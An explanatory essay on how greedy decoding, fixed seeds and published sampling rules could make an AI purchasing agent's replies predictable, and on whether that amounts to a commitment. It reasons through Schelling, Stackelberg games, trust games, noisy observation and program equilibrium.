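# Deterministic decoding and fixed seeds as commitment devices for AI agents

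## What do greedy decoding and a random seed fix in a language model's output?

A large language model reads text and computes how likely each possible next token is, where a token is a word or part of a word. An AI agent is a language model with instructions, memory and tools that acts for a person or a firm. Most agents pick each token by a random draw, so an agent can give different answers to the same request, and whoever deals with it cannot be sure which answer they will get.

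Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent has agreed to a supplier's quoted price for valves. The supplier has to buy the steel before the agent confirms the order. Once the steel is in the warehouse, the agent rereads the file and replies with one word: accept, counter or refuse. The supplier will buy the steel if it expects the agent to honour the quoted price, but may not if it fears a counter-offer after it has paid for the steel.

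The manufacturer could try to calm that fear by removing chance from the reply. It could have the agent always take the token with the highest score (greedy decoding), fix the number that starts the random draws (the seed), or publish its whole sampling procedure, meaning its rules for choosing tokens and seeds. Would that give the supplier something to rely on, and would it be a commitment, meaning a restriction on one's own later choice that is hard to undo and that the other side can see? No published study appears to test the whole idea, so the answer has to be pieced together from game theory, computer engineering and work on checking what AI companies run. All of these depend on what the settings do.

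The supplier is the agent's counterpart. The manufacturer is the operator, who configures the agent and can rewrite its instructions. Another company, the provider, often owns the hardware and runs the model for the operator.

### From context to probabilities

The model's context is everything it reads before it produces a token, including the supplier's messages, hidden instructions from the operator, and whatever the agent's tools have returned. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training. From the weights and the context, the model computes one score, called a logit, for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes the last step, in which the network compresses the context into a single list of numbers. Each token has its own list, and its logit measures how well the two lists align.

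Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A formula named softmax turns them into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and $T$ is the temperature, a number that the operator or provider sets, then

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all tokens. Let the purchasing agent's logits be 2.0 for accept, 1.5 for counter and 0.5 for refuse, with every other token too unlikely to matter (the numbers are invented). At temperature 1 the three exponentials are about 7.39, 4.48 and 1.65, they add up to 13.52, and the probabilities come out at about 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. Only the gaps between logits count. Adding ten to all three would leave the probabilities where they were.

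Temperature widens or narrows those gaps. At 0.5 the probability of accept rises to 0.71, and at 2 it falls to 0.44. Accept remains the most likely choice at any temperature, but how often the supplier gets its order depends a good deal on the setting.

Nothing so far is random. At each step, the model outputs the whole list of probabilities, and Aboulalaâ stresses that choosing a token from that list is a separate decision. The decoder is the rule for choosing the token.

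### Choosing the token

Greedy decoding is the simplest decoding method and always picks the token with the largest logit, which in the example is "accept". As the temperature approaches zero, softmax puts all the probability on that top token, so "temperature zero" and "greedy" usually mean the same thing.

The greedy answer may not be what the agent would most probably do, because greedy decoding chooses the most probable token one step at a time. Suppose the reply could open with "yes" at 0.40, "no" at 0.35 or "sorry" at 0.25, and that both "no" and "sorry" lead to a refusal. Greedy decoding opens with "yes", although the total probability of refusal is 0.60. Greedy and typical output differ much more over a longer reply. If the most probable token had probability 0.55 at each of ten steps, a random draw would reproduce the greedy text about once in 400 attempts.

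Other decoders draw at random, usually after removing the unlikely tokens. The usual way to remove them is top-p filtering. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as nucleus sampling. The decoder keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, drops the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. With $p$ at 0.85, it keeps accept and counter, which add up to 0.88, drops refuse, and rescales the two to 0.62 and 0.38. With $p$ at 0.9, it keeps all three. With $p$ at 0.5, it keeps only accept, so the random draw always gives the greedy answer.

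The order of these operations also matters, and Aboulalaâ notes that it is only a convention. With a temperature of 2 and $p$ of 0.85, a decoder that applies the temperature first gives accept and counter a combined probability of only 0.79, so refuse stays in. If the decoder filters first, using the temperature-1 probabilities, refuse is removed. If a manufacturer announced both numbers but not the order, the supplier could not tell whether a refusal was possible.

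Then comes the draw. One way to picture it is a line of length one, cut into pieces of 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, and a dart thrown at the line. Most current software for running models does something else with the same result, according to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, a paper on checking providers' output. It uses Gumbel-max sampling, which suits graphics processors because it needs no sorting and no running totals. The decoder adds a random number to each logit and takes the largest sum:

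$$x = \arg\max_v \left( \frac{z_v}{T} + G_v \right), \qquad G_v = -\log(-\log U_v)$$

Here each $U_v$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, and the double logarithm gives the noise $G_v$ a particular shape, the Gumbel distribution. On a computer the $U_v$ come from a pseudorandom generator, an arithmetic procedure whose output looks random but follows entirely from its starting number. That starting number is the seed. Two seeds give the purchasing agent two different replies:

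| | accept | counter | refuse | token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits alone (greedy) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | accept |
| Seed A adds 0.3, 1.2, −0.4 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 0.1 | counter |
| Seed B adds 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 1.0 | accept |

Over many seeds, accept wins 55% of the time, exactly as softmax prescribes. The proof is short. A Gumbel number falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Write $s_v$ for $z_v/T$ and $S$ for the sum of $e^{s_u}$ over all tokens. Token $v$ wins when its noisy score lands at some value $x$ and every other score lands lower, and adding up over all values of $x$ gives

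$$P(v \text{ wins}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{s_v} e^{-x} \exp(-S e^{-x})\,dx = \frac{e^{s_v}}{S}$$

which is the softmax formula again. The trick also works on a restricted set of options with scores that nobody has normalised, as *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) sets out, so it combines easily with top-p: the decoder sets the logits of the dropped tokens to minus infinity and carries on.

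### A function with one value

After the decoder has chosen a token, that token joins the context, the model computes new logits, the generator supplies new noise, and the process repeats. Every step follows from what came before. *Gumbel Straight Flow* (2026) accordingly treats the whole text as a deterministic mapping from the noise, and since the seed fixes the noise,

$$\text{output} = F(\text{weights}, \text{context}, \text{decoder}, \text{seed})$$

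$F$ has only one value for a given set of inputs, so anyone who holds all four inputs can compute the reply before or after the agent gives it. Greedy decoding doesn't use the seed, so three inputs are enough. This holds in principle, but *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that rounding in the hardware can change the logits enough to change the text.

The seed fixes the output only if the other sampling settings are fixed too. With seed A and the temperature lowered to 0.5, the scores become 4.3 for accept and 4.2 for counter, so the reply changes to accept. Changing the method of drawing can also change the reply. Suppose the seed puts the dart at 0.6. It hits counter if the pieces lie in the order accept, counter, refuse, but accept if that order is reversed. The order doesn't affect the probabilities, so textbooks can leave it unspecified, but it can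 change the outcome for a supplier with a single deal at stake. Karvonen and colleagues therefore list the model's architecture and weights, the numerical precision, the temperature, the filters and the seed in the specification that a provider must follow.

The context is the input that changes most easily. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) treats a language model as a fixed function with separate noise fed into it, so either can be changed while the other is held constant. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies this to student writing. It recovers noise that would have produced a given text, edits the prompt, and replays the same noise on the new logits. The output can differ even though the noise is the same. In the valve case, an extra line in the manufacturer's instructions might lower the logit for counter from 1.5 to 1.0. Seed A then gives accept, by 2.3 to 2.2.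 A different line could push the reply the other way.

Some sampling procedures make the random noise depend on the context. *MirrorMark* (2026), a paper on watermarking (hiding a statistical mark in machine-written text), describes a sampler that computes a new seed at each step from a secret key and the immediately preceding tokens. Changing a word then changes the noise as well as the logits. A published sampling procedure therefore has to include the rule for computing each seed, since a single number may not be enough.

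### Reproducible, predictable, committed

An output is reproducible if the same context and settings produce it again, and predictable if the counterpart can work it out before the agent produces it. Cohere, a model provider, titles its instructions for the seed setting "How to Get Predictable Outputs", but the page describes reproducibility, since sending the same request with the same seed returns the same tokens. If the manufacturer uses seed A and keeps it secret, its engineers can rerun the exchange and get "counter" every time, but the supplier can work out only that "accept" has a probability of 0.55, even if it knows the logits.

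An agent can also be predictable without being reproducible. If its logits overwhelmingly favor accepting, it may word its letter differently on every run and still accept every time. The supplier doesn't need a seed to predict acceptance, only good reason to believe that the logits favor it this strongly.

Commitment requires more than greedy decoding or a fixed seed. Suppose the manufacturer announces greedy decoding and gives the supplier the model and the full context. The supplier runs the model, sees it accept, and buys the steel. Someone at the manufacturer then adds "counter every offer once" to the instructions, and the agent, still decoding greedily, counters. The supplier's prediction was correct for the context it ran, but nothing bound the manufacturer to keep that context. A signed contract with a penalty can bind the manufacturer even if its agent samples at temperature 2 with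 a new seed each time, because the restriction is outside the model.

So determinism alone can't make a commitment, but it might be a useful part of one. If the other inputs stay the same and the supplier can tell that they have, a fixed decoder leaves the agent only one possible reply, and any other reply is evidence that somebody changed something. Whether a manufacturer would want its buying agent to be this predictable is a question for game theory, since predictability gains some suppliers' trust but gives others something to exploit.

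### Four ways to arrange it

The manufacturer can choose among four arrangements, which differ mostly in who knows the reply and when. The table is based on the strong assumption that both sides can run the model on the exact context.

| Arrangement | What the manufacturer knows before the supplier buys steel | What the supplier knows then |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | accept | accept |
| Seed published in advance | the reply: counter with seed A, accept with seed B | the same |
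| Seed sealed now, revealed afterwards | the reply | only the odds: 0.55, 0.33, 0.12 |
| Seed drawn in public after the terms are set | only the odds | only the odds |

To seal a seed, the manufacturer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short string from which nobody can feasibly recover the seed. Once the agent has replied, the manufacturer reveals the seed, and the supplier checks it against the fingerprint and replays the exchange. A public draw takes the seed from something neither side controls, such as a lottery result, after the two sides have fixed the context and the decoder. In the valve case, the draw would come after the steel purchase.

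Only greedy decoding and a published seed could give this supplier the information it wants before it buys steel. With a sealed seed or a public draw, the supplier still buys steel on a 55% chance, but it can check afterwards that the reply came from the announced odds and seed.

Many operators can't choose freely among them because they rent their models and can use only the settings that the provider exposes. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, including Opus 5, reject any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k value, so developers can't request greedy decoding. A user's table in an OpenAI forum thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists OpenAI's reasoning models as generally allowing no sampling parameters. Even where providers offer a seed setting, they promise little about reproducibility. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent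 with the new seed parameter* (2023), now archived, offered only a "best effort", and Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* uses the same phrase. Cohere warns that model updates may invalidate a seed. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has more control. vLLM, a widely used program for running such models, accepts a seed as an ordinary setting, and the operator can also record every other input to $F$.

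## When does an agent gain by making its choice predictable?

Being predictable helps the manufacturer only if the supplier likes what it predicts. If the supplier foresees a counter-offer, it keeps its money and there is no deal. Game theorists studied this problem, mostly under the name of commitment, for decades before language models existed. They also found cases where a player does better by staying partly unpredictable. Their theorems are about players and strategies in general, so applying them to a temperature setting is an inference.

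### Tying one's own hands

*An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the classic account by the economist Thomas Schelling, describes tactics that rest on "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In one of his examples, a buyer gets a better price by making his own options worse. The buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, so the buyer can't just claim that $16,000 is his limit. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $19,000 would now cost him $24,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

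A commitment like this bet has to be visible to the other side and hard to undo. If the seller can't see and understand the bet, Schelling says the buyer has given up flexibility needlessly. If the third party can cancel the bet, the seller might offer them a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise, in which case the third party would collect nothing.

The manufacturer wants to reassure the supplier, whereas Schelling's buyer wanted to pressure the seller, but reassurance needs the same two things. Schelling points out that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. A firm that nobody could sue would have trouble borrowing money or signing a contract. He argues that a deal needs a binding promise whenever one side can't control the other's final action and the other has an incentive to cheat. The valve purchase needs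 such a promise because the supplier pays for the steel before the agent replies.

Schelling also says that sending a human agent to bargain can strengthen a commitment if the agent's instructions are difficult or impossible to change and the other side can see that they are. He mentions a messenger whose employer has put too much distance between them for new orders to arrive before time runs out. An AI agent's operator can still rewrite its instructions a second before it replies, so using an AI agent does not by itself create this kind of commitment.

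### Leaders and followers

In 1934 the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described two firms that choose how much to produce, where one firm fixes its quantity first and the other responds. The first firm can earn more this way than if both chose at once. Game theorists now use "Stackelberg game" for any game in which a leader commits and a follower then picks its best reply. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, illustrates it with a small game. The leader picks a row and the follower picks a column, and each cell gives the leader's payoff first:

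| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose a leader chooses Up or Down and a follower chooses Left or Right. If both choose at once, the leader should play Up, which pays it one more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower expects Up and plays Left, so each gets 1. If the leader instead commits to Down before the follower moves, the follower does better with Right, and the leader gets 2 instead of 1.

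Conitzer's strict version of Schelling's two conditions is that the leader cannot backtrack and the follower sees the commitment before moving. He adds that if the leader merely says "I will play Down," the follower ignores the statement and plays Left, because the leader would still gain 1 by switching to Up.

The purchasing agent replies last, but the manufacturer can still be the leader if it fixes the rule for the reply before the supplier buys steel. Greedy decoding alone doesn't fix the rule, because the operator can change the temperature at any time without penalty, and the supplier can't see the change. The word "accept" looks the same whether it came from greedy decoding or a random draw. If the manufacturer announces that its agent runs at temperature zero, the supplier has no more reason to believe it than Conitzer's follower has to believe a promise to play Down.

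Even a locked and visible setting would commit the manufacturer only to choosing the token with the highest logit. The supplier would still have to find out whether that token is "accept".

### A trust game with three agents

A simple game with invented payoffs shows what certainty is worth. If the counterpart refuses to deal, both sides get 0. If it deals and the agent honours the deal, each side gets 2. If the agent breaks the deal, the counterpart loses 3 and the agent's side gains 3. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent honours the deal, and assume that the counterpart knows $q$ and cares only about its average payoff. When it deals, the average payoffs are

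$$\text{counterpart: } 2q - 3(1-q) = 5q - 3, \qquad \text{agent: } 2q + 3(1-q) = 3 - q$$

The counterpart breaks even at $q = 0.6$, so it deals only if the agent honours deals at least that often. The agent's payoff falls as $q$ rises, because it gets 3 from breaking a deal and 2 from honouring one. The agent's side therefore wants $q$ to be just high enough to get the deal.

Take three agents that honour 45%, 55% and 70% of the time when they sample, and suppose that the whole decision depends on one token. Greedy decoding then makes the likelier action certain. The payoffs below give the agent's first:

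| Chance of honouring when sampled | Payoffs when sampled | Action under greedy decoding | Payoffs under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0, 0 (no deal) | breaks | 0, 0 (no deal) |
| 0.55 | 0, 0 (no deal) | honours | 2, 2 |
| 0.70 | 2.3, 0.5 | honours | 2, 2 |

The agent with a 55% chance of honouring a deal gains most from greedy decoding. Under sampling, that chance is too low for the counterpart to risk a deal, so both sides get nothing. Greedy decoding makes the agent choose its more likely action, which is to honour the deal, so the counterpart accepts and each side gets 2.

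The counterpart stays away from the 45% agent whether the agent samples or decodes greedily, so the decoder matters only if the counterpart deals by mistake. In that case the counterpart loses 0.75 on average against the sampled agent and 3 every time against the greedy agent.

The 70% agent already gets deals without being certain to honour them. Switching to greedy decoding lowers its side's payoff by 0.3 per deal and raises the counterpart's by 1.5. An operator that looks only at its own payoff would therefore keep sampling, and a counterpart that is told "we can't offer deterministic decoding" might reasonably wonder whether the operator is refusing for this reason.

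All of this assumes that the counterpart knows $q$ and believes the decoder is as announced. If the counterpart can't check, the 45% agent's operator would want to claim greedy decoding and a 55% lean, so the counterpart would have to doubt the same claim from an honest operator.

### The greedy action can be the rarer one

Real agents usually write an opening or some reasoning before the decisive word, so the earlier problem with "yes", "no" and "sorry" comes back: greedy decoding can miss the agent's usual action. Suppose the agent's first token is X with probability 0.6 or Y with probability 0.4. After X it honours the deal with probability 0.45. After Y it always honours. The sampled agent then honours with probability

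$$0.6 \times 0.45 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.67$$

which is enough for the counterpart to deal. The greedy agent picks X because 0.6 is more than 0.4, then breaks the deal because 0.55 is more than 0.45. It never honours.

Suppose the supplier tested the sampled agent on a hundred imaginary orders and found that it honoured about 67. If the manufacturer then announced a switch to greedy decoding, the supplier would lose 3 on every order of this kind. It might still mistake the switch for an improvement, because the agent already honoured most of its deals.

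The greedy agent can also be more reliable than the sampled agent. If the agent honours with probability 0.55 after X and never after Y, the sampled agent honours only 33% of the time, while the greedy agent always does. In both cases, the supplier can learn little about the greedy agent from how often the sampled agent honours. The supplier has to test the agent with the decoder and context it will actually use.

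### Deposits and smart contracts

The supplier could also ask for money. Suppose the manufacturer puts 1.5 into escrow, meaning that a neutral third party holds it and pays it to the supplier if the agent breaks the deal. Breaking now brings the manufacturer 1.5 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 it gets by honouring. The supplier's loss from a broken deal shrinks from 3 to 1.5, and it breaks even at a much lower chance of honouring:

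$$2q - 1.5(1-q) \ge 0 \quad \Rightarrow \quad q \ge 0.43$$

With the deposit, even the 45% agent can do business while it samples with a fresh seed each time. The supplier makes 0.075 on an average deal and the manufacturer makes 1.725. If the manufacturer switches this agent to greedy decoding, the agent breaks every deal. The supplier then expects to lose 1.5 despite the deposit, so it again refuses to deal. The deposit still gives the manufacturer a reason to rewrite the agent's instructions so that it honours more deals, whatever the decoder.

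Escrow depends on the action and its price, so the supplier doesn't need to know how the agent picks its tokens. Lawyers and programmers have built several devices that don't require this knowledge. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists reputation, contracts, a social planner and trusted hardware, and treats a reputation as an asset that its owner puts up as collateral. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) contrasts legal contracts, where a wronged party goes to court, with smart contracts, which are computer programs, usually on a blockchain, that execute when preset conditions are met. It also mentions program games, in which agents submit programs to interact on their behalf.

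A smart contract could hold the manufacturer's 1.5 and pay it to the supplier automatically if no "accept" arrives by a deadline. The supplier can read the code and see the money. If the program has no release clause, the manufacturer can't undo the arrangement or persuade anyone to cancel it, which would also address the weak point in Schelling's bet.

The contract is limited by what it can observe. It can record that the word "accept" arrived on time, but someone has to report whether the manufacturer then paid the invoice or made up a complaint about the valves. Schelling (1956) describes the same problem with bribing a voter. The briber can't see how the voter votes in a secret ballot, so the two may have to tie the payment to the election result instead. Sun, Crapis and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, add that existing commitment devices have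 trouble with privacy and integrity, and with users or mediators who game the rules. Their evidence comes from blockchains, where algorithms already compete for large sums, and they ask whether techniques for AI cooperation would survive similar pressure.

Such a contract could include a decoder setting. The manufacturer might promise greedy decoding on a stated context and lose its deposit if a check shows that it used something else, which would make the setting hard to abandon. For most purposes, though, a deposit on honouring the order is simpler, and it protects the supplier even if the top token is "counter".

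### Committing to a probability

The leader can sometimes do better by committing to a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions with stated probabilities, than by committing to a single action. In Conitzer's game, the leader gets 2 by committing to Down. If it instead commits to Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51, the follower still slightly prefers Right, and the leader gets $0.49 \times 3 + 0.51 \times 2 = 2.49$ on average. As the leader raises the probability of Up toward 0.5, its average payoff approaches 2.5.

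Schelling found the same effect decades earlier. In one game in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), a player gets 2 from every definite commitment, 2.5 from committing to a coin flip, and up to 2.6 by adjusting the odds. He explains that a promise that works has to be kept, whereas a threat that works never has to be carried out. If the promised favour is larger than it needs to be and can't be divided, the player can give up less on average by promising only a chance of it.

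In the trust game, honouring is a promise of this sort. It gives the agent's side 1 less than breaking the deal, and the counterpart needs the probability of honouring, $q$, to be only 60%. The best commitment can be found with a method that Conitzer credits to his earlier work with Tuomas Sandholm and to Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir. For each possible reply by the follower, the leader finds the probabilities that maximise its own payoff while keeping that reply the follower's best, then picks the reply with the highest payoff. If the reply is "no deal", the agent gets 0. If the reply is "deal", the agent maximises $3 - q$ subject to $5q - 3 \ge 0$, which gives $q = 0.6$ and a payoff of 2.4, compared with 2 from a promise to honour for certain.

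At exactly 0.6, the counterpart gains nothing by dealing, so the agent gets 2.4 only if the counterpart deals when indifferent. The agent can avoid this problem with little loss by choosing 0.61, where the counterpart makes 0.05 on average and the agent still gets 2.39.

Committing to a mixture of actions is never worse for the leader than committing to a single action, because a single action is a mixture with all the probability in one place. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) proves that the leader's possible payoffs from committing to a mixture are also at least as good as what the same player gets when both sides choose at once and play a Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing only its own strategy. They are also at least as good as in a correlated equilibrium, where both players act on signals from a shared random device. *Leadership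 games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) extends the analysis to special cases with ties in the payoffs.

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* explains why a leader does at least as well by committing as it would in a Nash equilibrium, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The leader can always commit to its equilibrium strategy, and the follower's equilibrium reply is still a best reply to it. A different commitment may give the leader a higher payoff.

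These results cover only the leader's payoff. In the trust game the two payoffs add up to $4q$, so the total falls whenever the agent is less than certain to honour. When it honours with probability 0.6, the agent gets 2.4 and the counterpart gets nothing. Certain honouring would raise the total to 4, and if the payoffs are money, the counterpart could pay the agent 1 for that certainty. The agent would then have 3 and the counterpart 1, so both would be better off than under the mixture. If the two sides can bargain over the price, the agent's side may therefore want to sell certainty instead of withholding it.

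Conitzer also warns that committing to a mixture differs from drawing an action at random and then committing to the result, because the follower then sees the result before it moves. A manufacturer would make this mistake if it published a randomly drawn seed before the supplier bought steel. With $q$ at 0.6, the supplier would see 60% of the time that the deal will be honoured, and both sides would get 2. The other 40% of the time it would foresee the breach and not buy the steel, and both would get 0. Each side would average 1.2, so the manufacturer would lose half of the 2.4 it gets from the mixture, and the supplier would gain 1.2. To keep the mixture, the manufacturer has to hide the draw until the supplier has acted, while still proving that it used the stated odds. A later section covers how seeds might achieve this.

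### When a known action loses every round

Both players can gain in the trust game, but not in matching pennies. Each player shows a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player known to show heads loses every round.

Games like this arise in purchasing. Suppose a dishonest supplier hides faulty valves in one of two crates, and the manufacturer's agent has time to open only one. The agent scores 1 if it finds the valves and −1 if it doesn't. At temperature 1, it opens crate A with probability 0.55. A supplier that knows this puts the valves in crate B, so the agent finds them 45% of the time and loses 0.1 per delivery on average. With greedy decoding, the agent always opens crate A, so the supplier always uses crate B and the agent loses 1 per delivery. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers the probability of opening crate A to about 0.525 and halves the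 average loss to 0.05.

Publishing the seed is as bad as greedy decoding, because the supplier can compute which crate the agent will open. A secret seed protects the agent only until the supplier has seen its choice, because the agent will open the same crate again if the manufacturer reuses the seed on an identical context.

Conitzer makes the point with rock-paper-scissors, where announcing "rock" is foolish but announcing equal odds on all three moves does no harm. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, implies that in every two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who commits to the best mixture of moves neither gains nor loses by revealing the odds. The agent should therefore open each crate half the time, and the manufacturer can safely say so as long as the supplier can't predict the individual draws.

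Security agencies use the same mathematics, and Conitzer cites work for Los Angeles airport and the US Coast Guard. In these games, a defender spreads limited resources over many targets and an attacker chooses where to strike. Under a mild assumption, the defender's best mixed strategy to commit to is also an equilibrium strategy when the attacker can't observe it, so the defender needn't worry much about whether the attacker is watching.

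Most business relationships contain both kinds of game. Schelling's example is a limited war, in which a country wants its enemy to understand the limits it will respect but flies its aircraft at random times within them. A manufacturer might likewise want its supplier to be sure that the manufacturer's agent will honour the quoted price, but unable to predict which crate the agent will open. A single decoder setting can't serve both purposes. The operator could use greedy decoding for the reply to the order and a fresh random draw for the inspection, or have the agent pick the crate with an outside random-number tool.

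### Commitments seen through noise

A Stackelberg leader gains because the follower sees its commitment perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the leader's advantage.

In the trust game, suppose the manufacturer sets its agent either to honour or to break the deal, and the supplier then runs a check that is right 99% of the time. If both sides are certain that the agent will be set to honour, the supplier treats a "break" result as a false alarm and deals anyway. But if the supplier deals whatever the result, the manufacturer does better to set the agent to break and collect 3, so certain honouring cannot be an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium where neither side randomises, the agent breaks and the supplier stays away, which is the same outcome as with no check.

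This would be a problem for any scheme that relies on inspecting an agent's settings, because real inspections are sometimes wrong. But Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomise. When the noise is small, his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome.

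The trust game also has an equilibrium in which both sides randomize. The manufacturer sets the agent to honour the deal 99.3% of the time and to break it otherwise. The supplier always deals after a good report and deals about 66% of the time after a bad one. A bad report leaves the supplier indifferent between dealing and walking away because, given how rare both false alarms and real breaches are, the agent still has a 60% chance of honouring. The manufacturer is also indifferent, since both settings bring it 1.99 on average. Breaking earns more per deal but loses about a third of the deals. Neither side gains by changing its strategy, and the manufacturer gets almost the full 2 that a perfectly visible promise would bring. The manufacturer has reason to stay honest because the supplier sometimes walks away after a bad report, even though the report may well be wrong.

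The no-deal equilibrium still exists, so the two sides could end up in either. Van Damme and Hurkens show that one theory of how players settle on an equilibrium selects the one near Stackelberg's. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend the analysis to more players and show that, in games without special ties in the payoffs, at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation approximately survives small noise. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports a laboratory experiment with four versions of a game like Bagwell's, each with a signal of different quality, and found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players. AI agents might settle differently from these human players.

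Checking also costs money. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the follower has to pay even a little to observe the leader's action, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if it couldn't observe at all. A follower that is sure of the leader's action won't pay to look, and a leader that expects nobody to look has no reason to keep its commitment. Commitment regains its value in models where players are not fully rational and sometimes make mistakes.

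In the trust game, the benefit of commitment can survive even between fully rational players, if they randomise. Suppose an accurate check reduces the supplier's payoff by 0.1. In one equilibrium, the supplier checks a random third of its deals, walks away if it finds the agent set to break, and deals unchecked the rest of the time. The manufacturer sets its agent to honour about 97% of the time. The manufacturer averages 2 and the supplier about 1.83, so the supplier gets most of the benefit of a visible commitment without checking every deal. This works only if the manufacturer doesn't know in advance which deals the supplier will check.

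## What changes when a counterpart can run the agent before dealing with it?

A supplier that can only inspect the agent's settings still has to work out how the agent will respond. It could learn more by running a copy of the agent. If the manufacturer uses an open-weight model and shares the agent's instructions, memory and tool results, the supplier can send its planned message to the copy and read the reply before buying any steel. Game theorists call this simulating the other player.

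A counterpart that runs an exact copy of the agent once sees the reply the agent will actually give if the agent decodes greedily or uses a seed the counterpart also has. If the agent will draw a fresh seed when it replies, the counterpart sees only a reply the agent might give. It learns nothing from that run if it already knows the probability of each reply, and otherwise it needs many runs to estimate those probabilities.

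The estimate can take many runs. In the trust game, the supplier needed the agent to honour deals at least 60% of the time. If the true figure is 55%, a hundred runs will usually give an estimate between 45% and 65%, a range that includes the 60% threshold. About 2,500 runs narrow the range to 53–57%. If a single token determines the decision, the supplier can avoid these repeated runs because the copy computes that token's probability directly. But if the agent writes out some reasoning first, the probability depends on that reasoning, which can vary between runs, so the supplier again has to estimate it by running the copy many times.

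### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which the players hand in computer programs instead of choosing actions. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns an action. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, here with the payoffs that Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use:

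| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

When the ordinary game is played once, each player earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect and get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

Now suppose each player submits this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise defect." The two copies cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 0, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so exchanging code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

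The exchange works only because the rules require the submitted programs to be run. If a player could swap in a different program after the exchange, the other side would have compared its own code with a program that never plays. A supplier with a copy of the purchasing agent has the same problem, since testing the copy helps only if it matches the agent that replies.

Exact text matching is also brittle. If a programmer renames one variable, the program behaves as before but no longer matches, and its former partner defects. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, objects that any rewrite with the same behaviour defeats the comparison. The problem would be worse for language model agents. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent work for different firms and have different instructions, so their contexts would never match even if they ran the same model.

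A program can avoid this by reasoning about what the other program does. Duclaux and colleagues examine DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It cooperates if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. A sound proof system proves only true statements, so nobody can trick DupocBot into cooperating with a defector.

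When two DupocBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that both cooperate if the maximum proof length is large enough. Their argument uses Löb's theorem, which says that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. A short enough proof that the two programs cooperate would make them cooperate, so the theorem's condition holds and such a proof exists. Duclaux and colleagues have checked this result by computer.

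Nobody can yet write such proofs about a large language model. Glass thinks formal proofs about an adversary's code are hopeless in practice, even for ordinary programs. He recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, but the top three entries did not use it and played at random.

### Programs that run each other

Running the other program is easier than proving things about it. The simplest program that does this follows the rule "run the other program against me and copy what it does". That works if the other program always cooperates or always defects. But if both players submit this program and it is deterministic, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever halts or returns an action.

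Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) breaks the loop with a random draw. His program cooperates with a small probability $\varepsilon$ without running the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies what that program does. Two copies still simulate each other, but each level has probability $\varepsilon$ of stopping. The chance of getting past $n$ levels is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the program halts with probability one. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, it stops after 20 draws on average and goes beyond 100 less than 1% of the time. The two copies always cooperate, because the last level of the simulation cooperates and every level above copies it.

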